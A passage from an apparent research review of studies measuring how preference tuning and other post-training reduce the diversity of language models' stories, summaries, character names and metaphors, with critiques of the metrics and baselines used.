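That comparison sets one model against many authors, so it could exaggerate the narrowing. Comparing the five continuations of a single opening is fairer because it measures how much the model's style varies for one prompt. This variance was 83% of the base model's after SFT and between 37% and 43% after the two later stages, so most of the loss came with preference tuning. The step from SFT to DPO is also a cleaner comparison than the step from the base model to SFT, because the SFT and DPO versions received identical instructions, while the base model received only the story's opening.

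The tuned model also adapted its style less to the story it was continuing. Human *New Yorker* stories differed in style from the other two collections by up to 0.61 on the study's distance measure. The distance between the final model's continuations of stories from different collections was never more than 0.01.

Variation within each continuation shrank too. Li and colleagues measured how far each sentence moved from the topic of the one before, and how uneven those steps were. Human writing mixed small steps with sudden jumps and scored 0.105 for unevenness. The base model scored 0.096, which fell to 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO. The final model's steps were more even than those in human writing but slightly longer on average.

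Emotion was more muted in the final model's stories than in the base model's. A classifier found conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human writers' and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the final one, compared with 29% in human writing. A reader might notice this flatness from a single story, but the study did not test this with readers.

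These results conflict with the claim only if surface variety is a single quantity. Tulu 3's stories gained new word sequences, and OLMo's continuations lost variety of style. A model could easily do both by writing new sentences in the same style. The study did not compare the stories' plots, but a later comparison of OLMo versions does.

The narrowing of style may also depend on the model. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They found less conflict and surprise after tuning in every model family and every collection of stories, but the loss of stylistic variety was less consistent.

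### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

Summaries give a model much less freedom than stories. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries from it for each of 500 news articles. Their "syntactic diversity" is a length-corrected distinct-n score, so it measures wording rather than syntax. Their "semantic diversity" is 1 minus the average embedding similarity.

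The researchers tried several training methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, and KTO, which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. The table shows how the results depended on whether the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used Reddit posts or news articles.

| Training after SFT | Wording, SFT on Reddit | Meaning, SFT on Reddit | Wording, SFT on news | Meaning, SFT on news |
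|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

After SFT on Reddit posts, PPO reduced variety of wording by 27% and variety of meaning by 54%. DPO reduced them by 13% and 48%. Both methods reduced variety of meaning more than variety of wording, as far as the two different scales can be compared. KTO reduced each by about a tenth.

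After SFT on news articles, preference tuning had almost no effect on either measure. The model trained only on Reddit posts had been poor at summarising news. An LLM judge preferred its summaries to the reference 36% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained on news. Even without preference tuning, SFT on news reduced variety of meaning from 0.46 to 0.30. Some of the original 0.46 was therefore probably variety among bad summaries, which PPO removed as it raised the judge's preference rate to 60%. A good summary has to report what the article says, so its content can vary only a little.

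In another version of the experiment, the larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote news summaries for the smaller model to learn from. SFT on these summaries raised the judge's preference rate to 83% but lowered variety of meaning to 0.07 and variety of wording to 0.51. DPO on the same material left both kinds of variety almost unchanged, so the loss came from imitating the larger model's summaries, not from preference tuning.

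Models trained this way tended to use a template that opened with "The article discusses", whether the subject was food, a Greek island or football. The template's phrases appeared in about 10% of the models' summaries but only 0.2% of human-written ones. Karouzos and colleagues describe the collapse as "invisible to the LLM judge", because each summary was fluent and the judge compared it only with a reference for the same article. This directly supports the claim that judging outputs one at a time conceals repetition, although the judge here was a model, not a person.

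### Task, metric and stage

The table sets out how variety changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Wording or style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs, SFT to reinforcement learning (Shypula and colleagues) | No clear change | Less varied |
| Tulu 3 stories, SFT to DPO (Shypula and colleagues) | Slightly more varied wording | Less varied |
| Olmo 3 creative writing, base to final model (Karouzos and colleagues) | More varied wording | Less varied |
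| Story continuations, SFT to DPO (Li and colleagues) | Less varied style | Plot not compared |
| News summaries after SFT on Reddit, SFT to PPO (Karouzos and colleagues) | Less varied wording | Less varied, by more |
| News summaries after SFT on news, SFT to PPO (Karouzos and colleagues) | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Summaries, SFT to PPO (Kirk and colleagues) | Less varied wording | Less varied |
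| Colour associations, before and after tuning (Murthy and colleagues) | Not applicable | Usually less varied |

The first three rows fit the claim that wording stays varied while content narrows. The results for summaries do not, and the task largely explains why. A story can describe the same reunion or sacrifice with different names, places and images. But two summaries that report the same facts need many of the same names and numbers, so if their content converges, much of their wording must too.

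The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement about stories. Distinct-n scores for long stories are close to their maximum regardless of training, and they don't measure tone or rhythm, which style embeddings are meant to detect. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that in creative writing tuned models keep producing new sequences of words while their themes, and at least in OLMo their style, become more alike.

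It is still unclear how much of this is due to preference tuning. In OLMo 32B, the largest loss of stylistic variety among responses to a single prompt came at the DPO stage. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), as cited in Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, also found the steepest drop at DPO. But in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the variety in meaning and DPO removed very little. One possible reason for the difference is that when SFT data teaches a model a narrow way to answer, little variety is left for preference tuning to remove.

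## Short stories compared by plot

Tuned versions of OLMo write in a narrower range of styles than earlier versions, but style and plot can vary independently. To compare plots, researchers have to look at what happens in the stories, either with a language model's help or by asking readers.

### Endings for a story by Kafka

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of this story and collected 100 endings. None of them resembles Kafka's. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16.

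To count such repetition, the researchers split a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. They cut the story off after each segment and had a model write 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checked whether each continuation contained a plot development similar to the one in a later segment of the original, ignoring names and specific objects. Write p(i, j) for the share of continuations from cut j that repeat segment i. The segment's uniqueness score is

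score(i) = −Σ λʲ log p(i, j) / Σ λʲ, summed over the cuts j before segment i,

with λ set at 0.9. Early cuts count for more, because a repeat is more telling when the model has read little of the story.

A segment scores 0.7 if half of the continuations repeat it and 3.0 if one in 20 does. In the published examples, segments with no repeats score 13.8. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers find any repeats, and they find more in a larger sample. In one test, they built a story by choosing the most unusual of 100 candidates at every step. The story scored as high as human writing when they checked it against 20 continuations, but against 100 it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below a human story for the same prompt.

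The main test used 50 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and 50 summaries of television episodes. Stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored well below human ones. Llama 3's stories scored almost as low when compared with GPT-4's continuations as when compared with Llama 3's own. The difference was at most 1.6 points on average, while Llama 3's stories scored more than 6 points below human ones. Both models are now old, but the result was early evidence that different companies' models share plot elements.

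The method depends on GPT-4 recognising a plot element when it is reworded. On 20 pairs of segments, its answers correlated at 0.85 with the average judgement of four people, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.33 for self-BLEU. Paraphrasing ten human-written stories lowered the uniqueness scores by only 4%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's story may seem novel to someone who has read few of them and banal to someone who has read many. They did not test this, but another of their experiments is relevant. Four people read nine of Llama 3's stories segment by segment and rated how surprising each segment was. Although the raters did not see the other continuations, their ratings correlated with the uniqueness scores at 0.55. A reader of one story can thus sense that a development is predictable, and predictable developments are often the ones a model repeats. But that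 reader cannot know that a less obvious detail, such as the bakery, appears in one in six endings.

The score is limited as a measure of how people differ from models because it is based on comparing each human story with a model's continuations, not with other people's stories. Human stories could score highly because models write differently from people, even if people repeated each other as often as models do.

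### Choosing the closer of two stories

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this problem by collecting human stories in pairs. They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two writers posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt.

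Readers saw a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. The method comes from a research competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026). In one of the competition's training examples, the reference is about a woman who loses her purse and a man who finds and returns it. In the first candidate, a man finds his own lost backpack, and in the second, a stranger returns a man's lost ring. The second is closer because it also ends with someone else returning the lost item. Hatzel and colleagues argue that such choices are easier than ratings because it is hard to define the points on a similarity scale so that everyone uses them the same way.

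Thennal and Hatzel told readers to compare themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, setting, names and length. One reader in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 story triplets, and they agreed on 86.

| Reference | Candidates | Triplets | Readers' choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model A again, or a human | 7 | Model A, 100% | 100% |
| Model A | Model B, or a human | 28 | Model B, 91% | 89% |
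| Model A | Model A again, or model B | 18 | Model A, 89% | 89% |
| Human | Another human, or a model | 11 | The model, 73% | 100% |
| Human | Two different models | 11 | No expected answer | 73% |
| Model A | Models B and C | 25 | No expected answer | 76% |

In the second row, where the reference came from a model, the published percentages imply that both readers chose another model's story over the human one in 24 of 28 triplets. These pairs of stories came from different models, often from different companies, so the objection to comparing one model with many human authors does not apply here.

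The evidence that people's stories differ more from each other than from a model's is weaker. It comes from 11 triplets, 8 of which favoured the model. If each choice were a coin toss, a result at least this favourable to the model would occur about 11% of the time.

The 86% agreement also applies mainly to easy choices. Readers can recognise a shared plot when the alternative is clearly different, but they are less reliable with finer distinctions. In the earlier competition, the organisers kept only triplets on which two language models disagreed, and two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 (67%), when guessing would give about 50%.

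To cover more stories, Thennal and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarise the theme, events and outcome of each one, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method matched 82% of the readers' judgements. The writing style of the original stories should have little effect on the results, because the method compares only summaries.

Across 53,240 triplets, a model's story was closer to a human story than to another model's only 9% to 17% of the time. Self-similarity is how often the candidate chosen as closer came from the same source as the reference, when such a candidate was available. It was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models but 30.8% for people, so in 69% of cases a model's story was closer to the human reference story than another person's story was. This is close to the readers' 73%. The 69% figure comes from 880 triplets, but these reuse the same 44 pairs of human stories.

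### Why the rates depend on the other stories

A self-similarity of 85% means that in 85% of comparisons, a second story by the same model was closer to the first than the competing candidate was. The figure depends on what the competitor was, and it is not the share of the model's stories that have the same plot.

Suppose plots lie along a line, with two human stories at 0 and 10 and every model's story at 5. Each human story is closer to the models' stories than to the other human story, so human self-similarity is 0%. If the models' stories were all at 30 instead, each human story would be closest to the other, and human self-similarity would be 100%, even though the human stories are the same distance apart as before.

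The same shift appeared when GPT-5 judged smaller pools of stories directly. Self-similarity for the same human stories was 6.8% in a pool with Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Kimi, 21.6% with mid-sized open models, and 50.0% with three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that larger models write a generic story that resembles many individual human stories but lacks the variety among them, while OLMo's stories are very different from all the human ones. The models differed between pools in training and developer as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of these moved their stories closer to human writing.

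These three figures count only the triplets for which GPT-5 reported the highest confidence, and its instructions also covered tone and style. They are therefore not directly comparable with the 30.8% from the summaries, which combines all 11 sources.

### OLMo's plots after each stage of training

The three OLMo versions came from successive stages of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT version had the lowest self-similarity of all ten models, at 62.6% in the full pool. It was also lowest when GPT-5 judged the OLMo pool separately, at 66.7%. In that pool, the DPO and reinforcement learning versions each wrote stories similar to their own second attempts and to each other's.

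This matches what Li and colleagues found for style in a larger OLMo model, where most of the loss of stylistic variety for a given opening came at the DPO stage. It is also the most direct evidence so far that plots become more alike during preference tuning. But the study left out the base model, which did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so it could not detect variety lost during SFT. Its results therefore do not contradict the finding that SFT removed most of the variety of meaning in Olmo 3's reasoning version.

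Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% for the SFT version but hardly changed it for the two later versions. A smaller model trained on GPT-5's choices judged these triplets, so the figures differ from those above. Changing the top-p cut-off had no consistent effect. Even at a temperature of 1.0, the SFT version's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another version's.

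The researchers also had the models in each pool take turns, showing each one all the earlier model-written stories and asking for a story as different from them as possible. This reduced self-similarity, but the models' stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones.

In *NoveltyBench*, by contrast, some models given a similar request were about as varied as eight human writers. The two results are compatible because *NoveltyBench* measures whether each new answer is usefully different from the earlier ones, while the triplets measure which stories are relatively close. A model could write ten distinct plots that all resemble each other more than they resemble anything a person wrote. The *NoveltyBench* measure matters more for a user who wants ten options.

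### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Names are easier to count than plots, and their repetition is even more noticeable. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four smaller models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name was roughly 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

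The researchers searched OLMo 3's public training data for the source of the 11 words. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of them, but the share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This suggests that the later stages amplified a pattern that was rare in the examples, but nobody retrained the model without those stories to confirm it. Much of the training data also consists of fan fiction and other requests with their own characters, which leave less room for a stock name than "Write a story" does.

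Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested ways to stop this repetition. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages, most of them built around five pictograms or words that had to appear in order. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N named characters, the chance that two random characters share a name is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) ).

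Without any intervention, the average rate of name repetition was 7.3%, about what it would be if a model chose evenly among 14 names. The formula doesn't need a list of names suspected of overuse, so it also detects newly overused ones. The researchers split the total into repetition of names that were already common and repetition of other names.

In the paper, banning each model's 20 most common names almost eliminated repetition of those names, but repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, started using Hemlock. Total repetition still fell by more than three quarters. The ban also reduced the share of characters in English-language stories whose names appear in official records, from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

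The most effective method had the model write a story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program then chose a set whose names it had rarely used. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, and the names were more realistic than under the ban.

Changing the names had little effect on the rest of the story. A milder version of the method lowered the average embedding similarity between stories by only 0.013. Dropping the required pictograms from the prompt had a larger effect, raising average similarity from 0.271 to 0.312 and the share of near-duplicates from 38% to 71%. Much of the variety in these stories therefore came from the prompt rather than the model.

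Replacing characters' names without changing the plot may even make repetition harder to notice, because experienced readers recognise names such as Elara Voss as typical of language models. The result shows how easily similar stories can be made to look more varied, but it does not show that training teaches models to do this, since researchers added the surface variety deliberately.

### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt

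If a prompt asks for a detective and a car from the future, the stories written for it will share those elements no matter who writes them. Thennal and Hatzel accounted for this by giving people and models the same prompts. Another approach is to compare models' answers to the same prompt with their answers to similar prompts.

Sedaghat Payam (2026) compared human and model stories from an existing collection in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had built the collection for *StoryScope* by asking Gemini to infer a prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and having five models write a new story from each prompt. Gemini then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Based on these answers, the human stories were spread about 22% more widely around their average than each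 model's stories were. About 79% of the models' stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of the human ones. But the human authors had never seen the prompts, so the collection can't show how similar people's stories would be if they were given the same instructions.

Sedaghat Payam left out the human stories and used 213 of the questions, on matters such as plot, characters and perspective. For each pair of models, D(same) is the average difference between their stories for one prompt. D(matched) is the average difference when the second model's story answers one of the three most similar other prompts. The index of convergence is

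( D(matched) − D(same) ) / D(matched).

The index came to 0.409, so stories written for the same prompt differed 41% less than stories written for similar prompts. Removing the questions most closely related to each prompt lowered it only to 0.406.

The index was much more sensitive to the choice of similar prompts. It fell to 0.250 when the control was the single closest prompt and the sample included only the 690 prompts with a very close match. It was 0.174 under a still stricter limit, which left 383 prompts. So part of the apparent convergence probably reflects details in one prompt that the control prompts lacked, although the stricter limits also changed which prompts were in the sample.

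The index also depended on the labels. Sedaghat Payam recoded 14 features in 400 stories, starting from labels suggested by an AI system and checking them against the text. For the same 40 prompts, the index was 0.380 with Gemini's labels and 0.187 with the new ones. The study does not establish which set is more accurate, and one person checked all the new labels. Labelling plots is hard for models in general. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the best of seven models correctly identified only 36% of the plot functions in two passages of Chinese web fiction.

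The index also cannot detect plots that models repeat regardless of the prompt. If every model answered every prompt with the story of Elias and his lighthouse, stories for the same prompt would be no closer than stories for different prompts, and the index would be zero. Thennal and Hatzel also tested triplets in which all three stories answered different prompts. GPT-5 still usually judged a model's story closer to another model's than to a human one, though it chose the human story up to 32% of the time. Sharing a prompt therefore makes models' stories more alike but does not explain all of the resemblance.

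### What evaluators ask

The readers in the triplet study had little more information than an ordinary preference labeller, who also sees short answers to the same prompt, but they could still tell that two models had written similar stories. People who rated whole sets could also distinguish varied ideas from varied wording. Preference labels don't record these judgements, so labellers may fail to flag similar outputs partly because of the question they are asked.

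Nobody rated each story's novelty separately, so the study doesn't show that the same readers would have missed the repetition if they had judged the stories one at a time. A direct test would have one group rate single stories for originality and another group compare the same stories in triplets. If the first group gave high marks to stories with common plots and the second group matched those stories easily, the difference would come from the tasks the groups were given.

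Developers could use triplets to check whether a new version of a model repeats its plots more than the last one. They would need to keep the prompts, the human stories and the competing models fixed, since changing any of them can change the rates. Thennal and Hatzel paid readers $1.30 per triplet, allowing about four minutes for each, so 1,000 judgements would cost $1,300. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but the three they tested disagreed with readers on about a fifth of the choices.

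## Metaphors about time and the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Metaphors are a convenient test of whether models share ideas because readers can usually agree on what a metaphor compares its subject to, while they may disagree about whether two stories have the same plot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and each other even on requests with many good answers. Their best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

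Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), partly using answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. They concluded that the published evidence did not establish the effect, but they did not claim that models' answers are diverse.

### Fifty answers from each of 25 models

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o identified 26,070 of 37,426 short English requests as allowing several good answers, and these make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative content, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15% ask for ideas, such as a smartwatch feature for elderly people.

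The main experiments used 100 of these prompts. Three people judged each one, and a majority agreed that it was open-ended in 89 cases. In 35% of the individual judgements, the person thought the prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers, but in 19% they thought it had fewer than three, which would make similar answers less surprising.

The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model and prompt, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while the similarity between answers to different prompts was between 0.1 and 0.2.

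Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Qwen example is weaker evidence of convergence because both models come from the same developer.

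Another test pooled all 1,250 answers to a prompt and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about 8 of the 25 models. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. At the opposite extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random would include about 22 models, since each model has a 12.5% chance of being absent. The observed 8 lies between these extremes, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied writers.

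Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the repetition depended on exact wording. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and 42 models answered every version. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same version and 0.78 between answers to an original and its paraphrase. People who make the same request in their own words are therefore still likely to get similar answers.

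### How automatic raters score equally good answers

The same paper examined whether reward models and LLM judges recognise that different answers can be equally good. For each of 50 prompts, people rated 15 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers. Each answer and each pair received 25 independent judgements, giving 31,250 judgements in total. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

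The researchers compared these judgements with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges. They also tested 56 language models, scoring each answer by how predictable it was to the model. All three kinds of score matched people's average ratings less well among answers of similar quality, and among answers that divided the raters.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, so training overvalues some good answers at the expense of others. This could considerably narrow the range of answers a model gives, because preference tuning turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

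Some of the drop, however, occurs because the selected answers vary less in quality. Suppose the quality of a set of answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 0.89. If the researchers keep only answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.51 even though the judge is no less accurate. The team got consistent results with other ways of selecting similar answers, but any such selection has this effect.

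A fairer test would check whether a second panel of 25 people agrees with the first panel more closely than the reward models do on the same answers. The experiment also doesn't show which answers the reward models overrate. They could be the most common ones, as typicality bias would predict, or the errors could be unrelated to how common an answer is.

### What similarity to expect without repetition

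An average similarity of 0.8 looks very high next to the 0.1 or 0.2 for answers to different prompts, such as a description of an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same prompt would also score far higher than 0.1 or 0.2, simply because they would write about the same subject, in the same language and at a similar length.

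Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter null baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang's team had shared answers from 43 models, and Schaeffer's team used them to estimate this baseline in two ways. In the first, a program grouped the embeddings of the answers to each of 50 prompts, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. In the second, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and labelled each answer's main idea.

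| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, any ideas, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | Not given | 81% | 61% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it does not show that two answers share an idea. But the original figure of 61% is 1.9 to 3.1 times as high as those rates, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real.

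The size of the residual is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of response pairs, but it seems to come from a chart that sorts prompts by the average similarity of their answers. If so, the ratio compares prompt averages with individual pairs. The 61% is also based on answers from the same model, whereas the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models, so most of those pairs probably contain answers from two different models.

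Against the stricter baseline, the lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about what different ideas alone would produce, and the highest, 0.82, is well above it.

A single threshold cannot work for every prompt, because the baseline varies so much. With the grouping method, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across prompts. An average similarity of 0.80 can therefore describe very different sets of answers. Suppose 80% of answers compare time to a river and the rest each use a different image. About 64% of pairs then share an idea. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.85 and the others 0.70, the average is 0.80. For a prompt that demands a rigid format, answers with entirely different ideas could have the same average.

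Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well similarity identifies shared ideas. A pair of answers labelled with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair labelled with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But the stricter baseline may be too high. If the labels divide ideas too finely, some pairs that share an idea count as different and raise the baseline. Models also wrote all the answers, so if they share a style when they write about the same subject, that similarity becomes part of the baseline even though it is itself a kind of homogeneity.

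Whether outputs appear to converge depends on the measure as well as the baseline. Sedaghat Payam found convergence in labelled features of stories, but it did not appear in an adjusted embedding measure, where the difference was −0.004 (95% interval −0.022 to 0.017).

### One dominant metaphor

Jiang and colleagues illustrated the Artificial Hivemind with a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The chart used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It shows only the first two of these directions, so answers that look close together on the chart may be far apart in the others.

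Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 subjects. The first two directions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in these metaphors, and only 18% to 19% of the variation in the answers about time that Jiang's team had shared.

Three clustering programs that used the full embeddings also found more than two groups at their main settings. But for the same shared answers, they found 4, 5 and more than 40 groups, so these counts are a poor guide to how many ideas there were.

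For a more direct count, Claude Fable 5 read each answer and recorded everything the answer compared time to. In the new collection of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. In the 2,150 answers from Jiang's team, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving.

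The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers to this prompt are even more repetitive than it suggested, because one metaphor dominates instead of two. To check the labels, a separate copy of Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 answers from each collection without seeing the original labels. The main metaphor it chose was among the original labels for all 100 answers from the new collection and 96 from the older one. Since the same model produced both sets of labels, this shows that the labels are consistent, but not that a person would agree with them.

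Answers about time were also unusually repetitive. When Claude Fable 5 labeled each answer with a single main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change. The figure was 23% for nature and 24% for hope, food and silence. The river metaphor is therefore a poor guide to how repetitive models are in general, although even for nature, nearly a quarter of the answers from 15 models had the same main idea.

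### Menus of metaphors

Counting every mention of a metaphor in the 750 new answers gives an effective number of 6.23, which seems high given that four answers in five mention a river. It is this high because 132 answers gave several metaphors, although the prompt asked for one. These answers came from five of the 15 models. Three Gemini models gave several metaphors in more than 80% of their answers, while the five OpenAI models never did.

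Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. The table shows how the most common metaphors were split between these answers and menus.

| Metaphor | Single answers (617) | Menus that include it (132) | Menus that list it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 525 (85%) | 79 (60%) | 45 |
| Sculptor | 22 (4%) | 116 (88%) | 42 |
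| Pickpocket | 32 (5%) | 91 (69%) | 24 |
| Weaver | 24 (4%) | 78 (59%) | 5 |
| Fire | 0 | 45 (34%) | 0 |
| Train | 0 | 31 (23%) | 0 |

A menu contained 4.6 metaphors on average, so someone who read a single menu would have seen real variety. But a sculptor appeared in 88% of menus and a pickpocket in 69%, so a second user who received a menu would probably have seen much the same selection. The effective number of 6.23 combines this variety within answers with variety across answers. Of the 37 metaphors in the collection, 26 appeared only in menus.

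Counting only the first metaphor from each menu gives every answer equal weight. Using the published counts, the effective number of metaphors is then about 2.6 for the whole collection and about 4.9 for the menus alone, so the models that offered menus also listed the river first less often. The menus therefore reflected some real variety, but counting every metaphor in them made the collection look over twice as varied as counting one per answer.

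One model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had an even larger effect on the older collection. Its 50 answers were brainstorming lists with about 26 comparisons each, and they contained 37% of all metaphor mentions. Excluding them lowered the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

If raters who see one answer at a time prefer menus, training could teach models to write menus without widening their repertoire, which would fit the claim that training rewards the appearance of variety. Neither study tested whether raters or reward models prefer menus, or whether any of these models learned to write them during preference tuning.

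### Rewording the prompt

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place, and argued that developers need to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that human evaluations of min-p had never shown that it increases diversity, so min-p's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They added that Jiang's team had not tested any change to training.

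They then tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" on the 15 models and 12 subjects. In one, they asked for an original metaphor without clichés. In another, they told the model to consider what most language models would write and choose something else. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery had the largest effect of the five.

One measure was effective rank, the effective number of directions in which a set of embeddings varies. It uses each direction's share of the total variance in place of each idea's share of the answers. The table compares the original prompt with the poet version.

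| Measure, averaged over 12 subjects | Original prompt | Poet version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Average dissimilarity of embeddings | 0.34 | 0.44 | +30% |
| Effective number of labelled ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | +19%, not significant |

Effective rank can detect variety that a count of ideas misses, because it measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions, regardless of its size. A tight group of answers can therefore score highly if small differences in wording point in many directions. Of the 12 subjects, time had the most similar answers within individual models by average similarity, but the second most diverse by effective rank.

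The count of ideas has the opposite weakness. Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 answers for each subject and version of the prompt, but the researchers counted only ideas that appeared at least 10 times and left answers with rarer ideas unclassified. The unclassified share rose from 20% with the original prompt to between 39% and 45% with the two rewordings they checked this way.

For example, suppose 100 answers contain 40 rivers, 20 thieves, 20 weavers and 20 images that appear once each. A rewording then replaces 20 of the rivers with new images that each appear once. Under the rule that an image must appear at least 10 times to count, the effective number of ideas rises only from 2.8 to 3.0, but it would rise from 6.9 to 16.6 if every image counted.

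The real unclassified answers might contain many new ideas, or they might be muddled images that are hard to label. The labels would be the same either way, so the test doesn't show whether rewording added ideas or mainly changed the language.

There is better evidence that rewording reduced repetition of the most common idea. Among answers with a classified idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34% with the poet version and to 35% with the instruction to avoid the usual choice. Length does not explain the gain in embedding diversity, since the poet version also produced the shortest answers. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers, including those with less common metaphors.

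Rewording made each model's own answers more varied but did less to separate the models from each other. With four of the five rewordings, the average dissimilarity between the models' typical answers fell by 3% to 12%, although effective rank rose slightly.

### Without human answers to compare

The university's article about the award suggests that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different answers. Neither research team measured this. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that choose the river may be reproducing a common human habit. The models would be about as concentrated as people if about 80% of people also chose the river, but much narrower if only 20% did.

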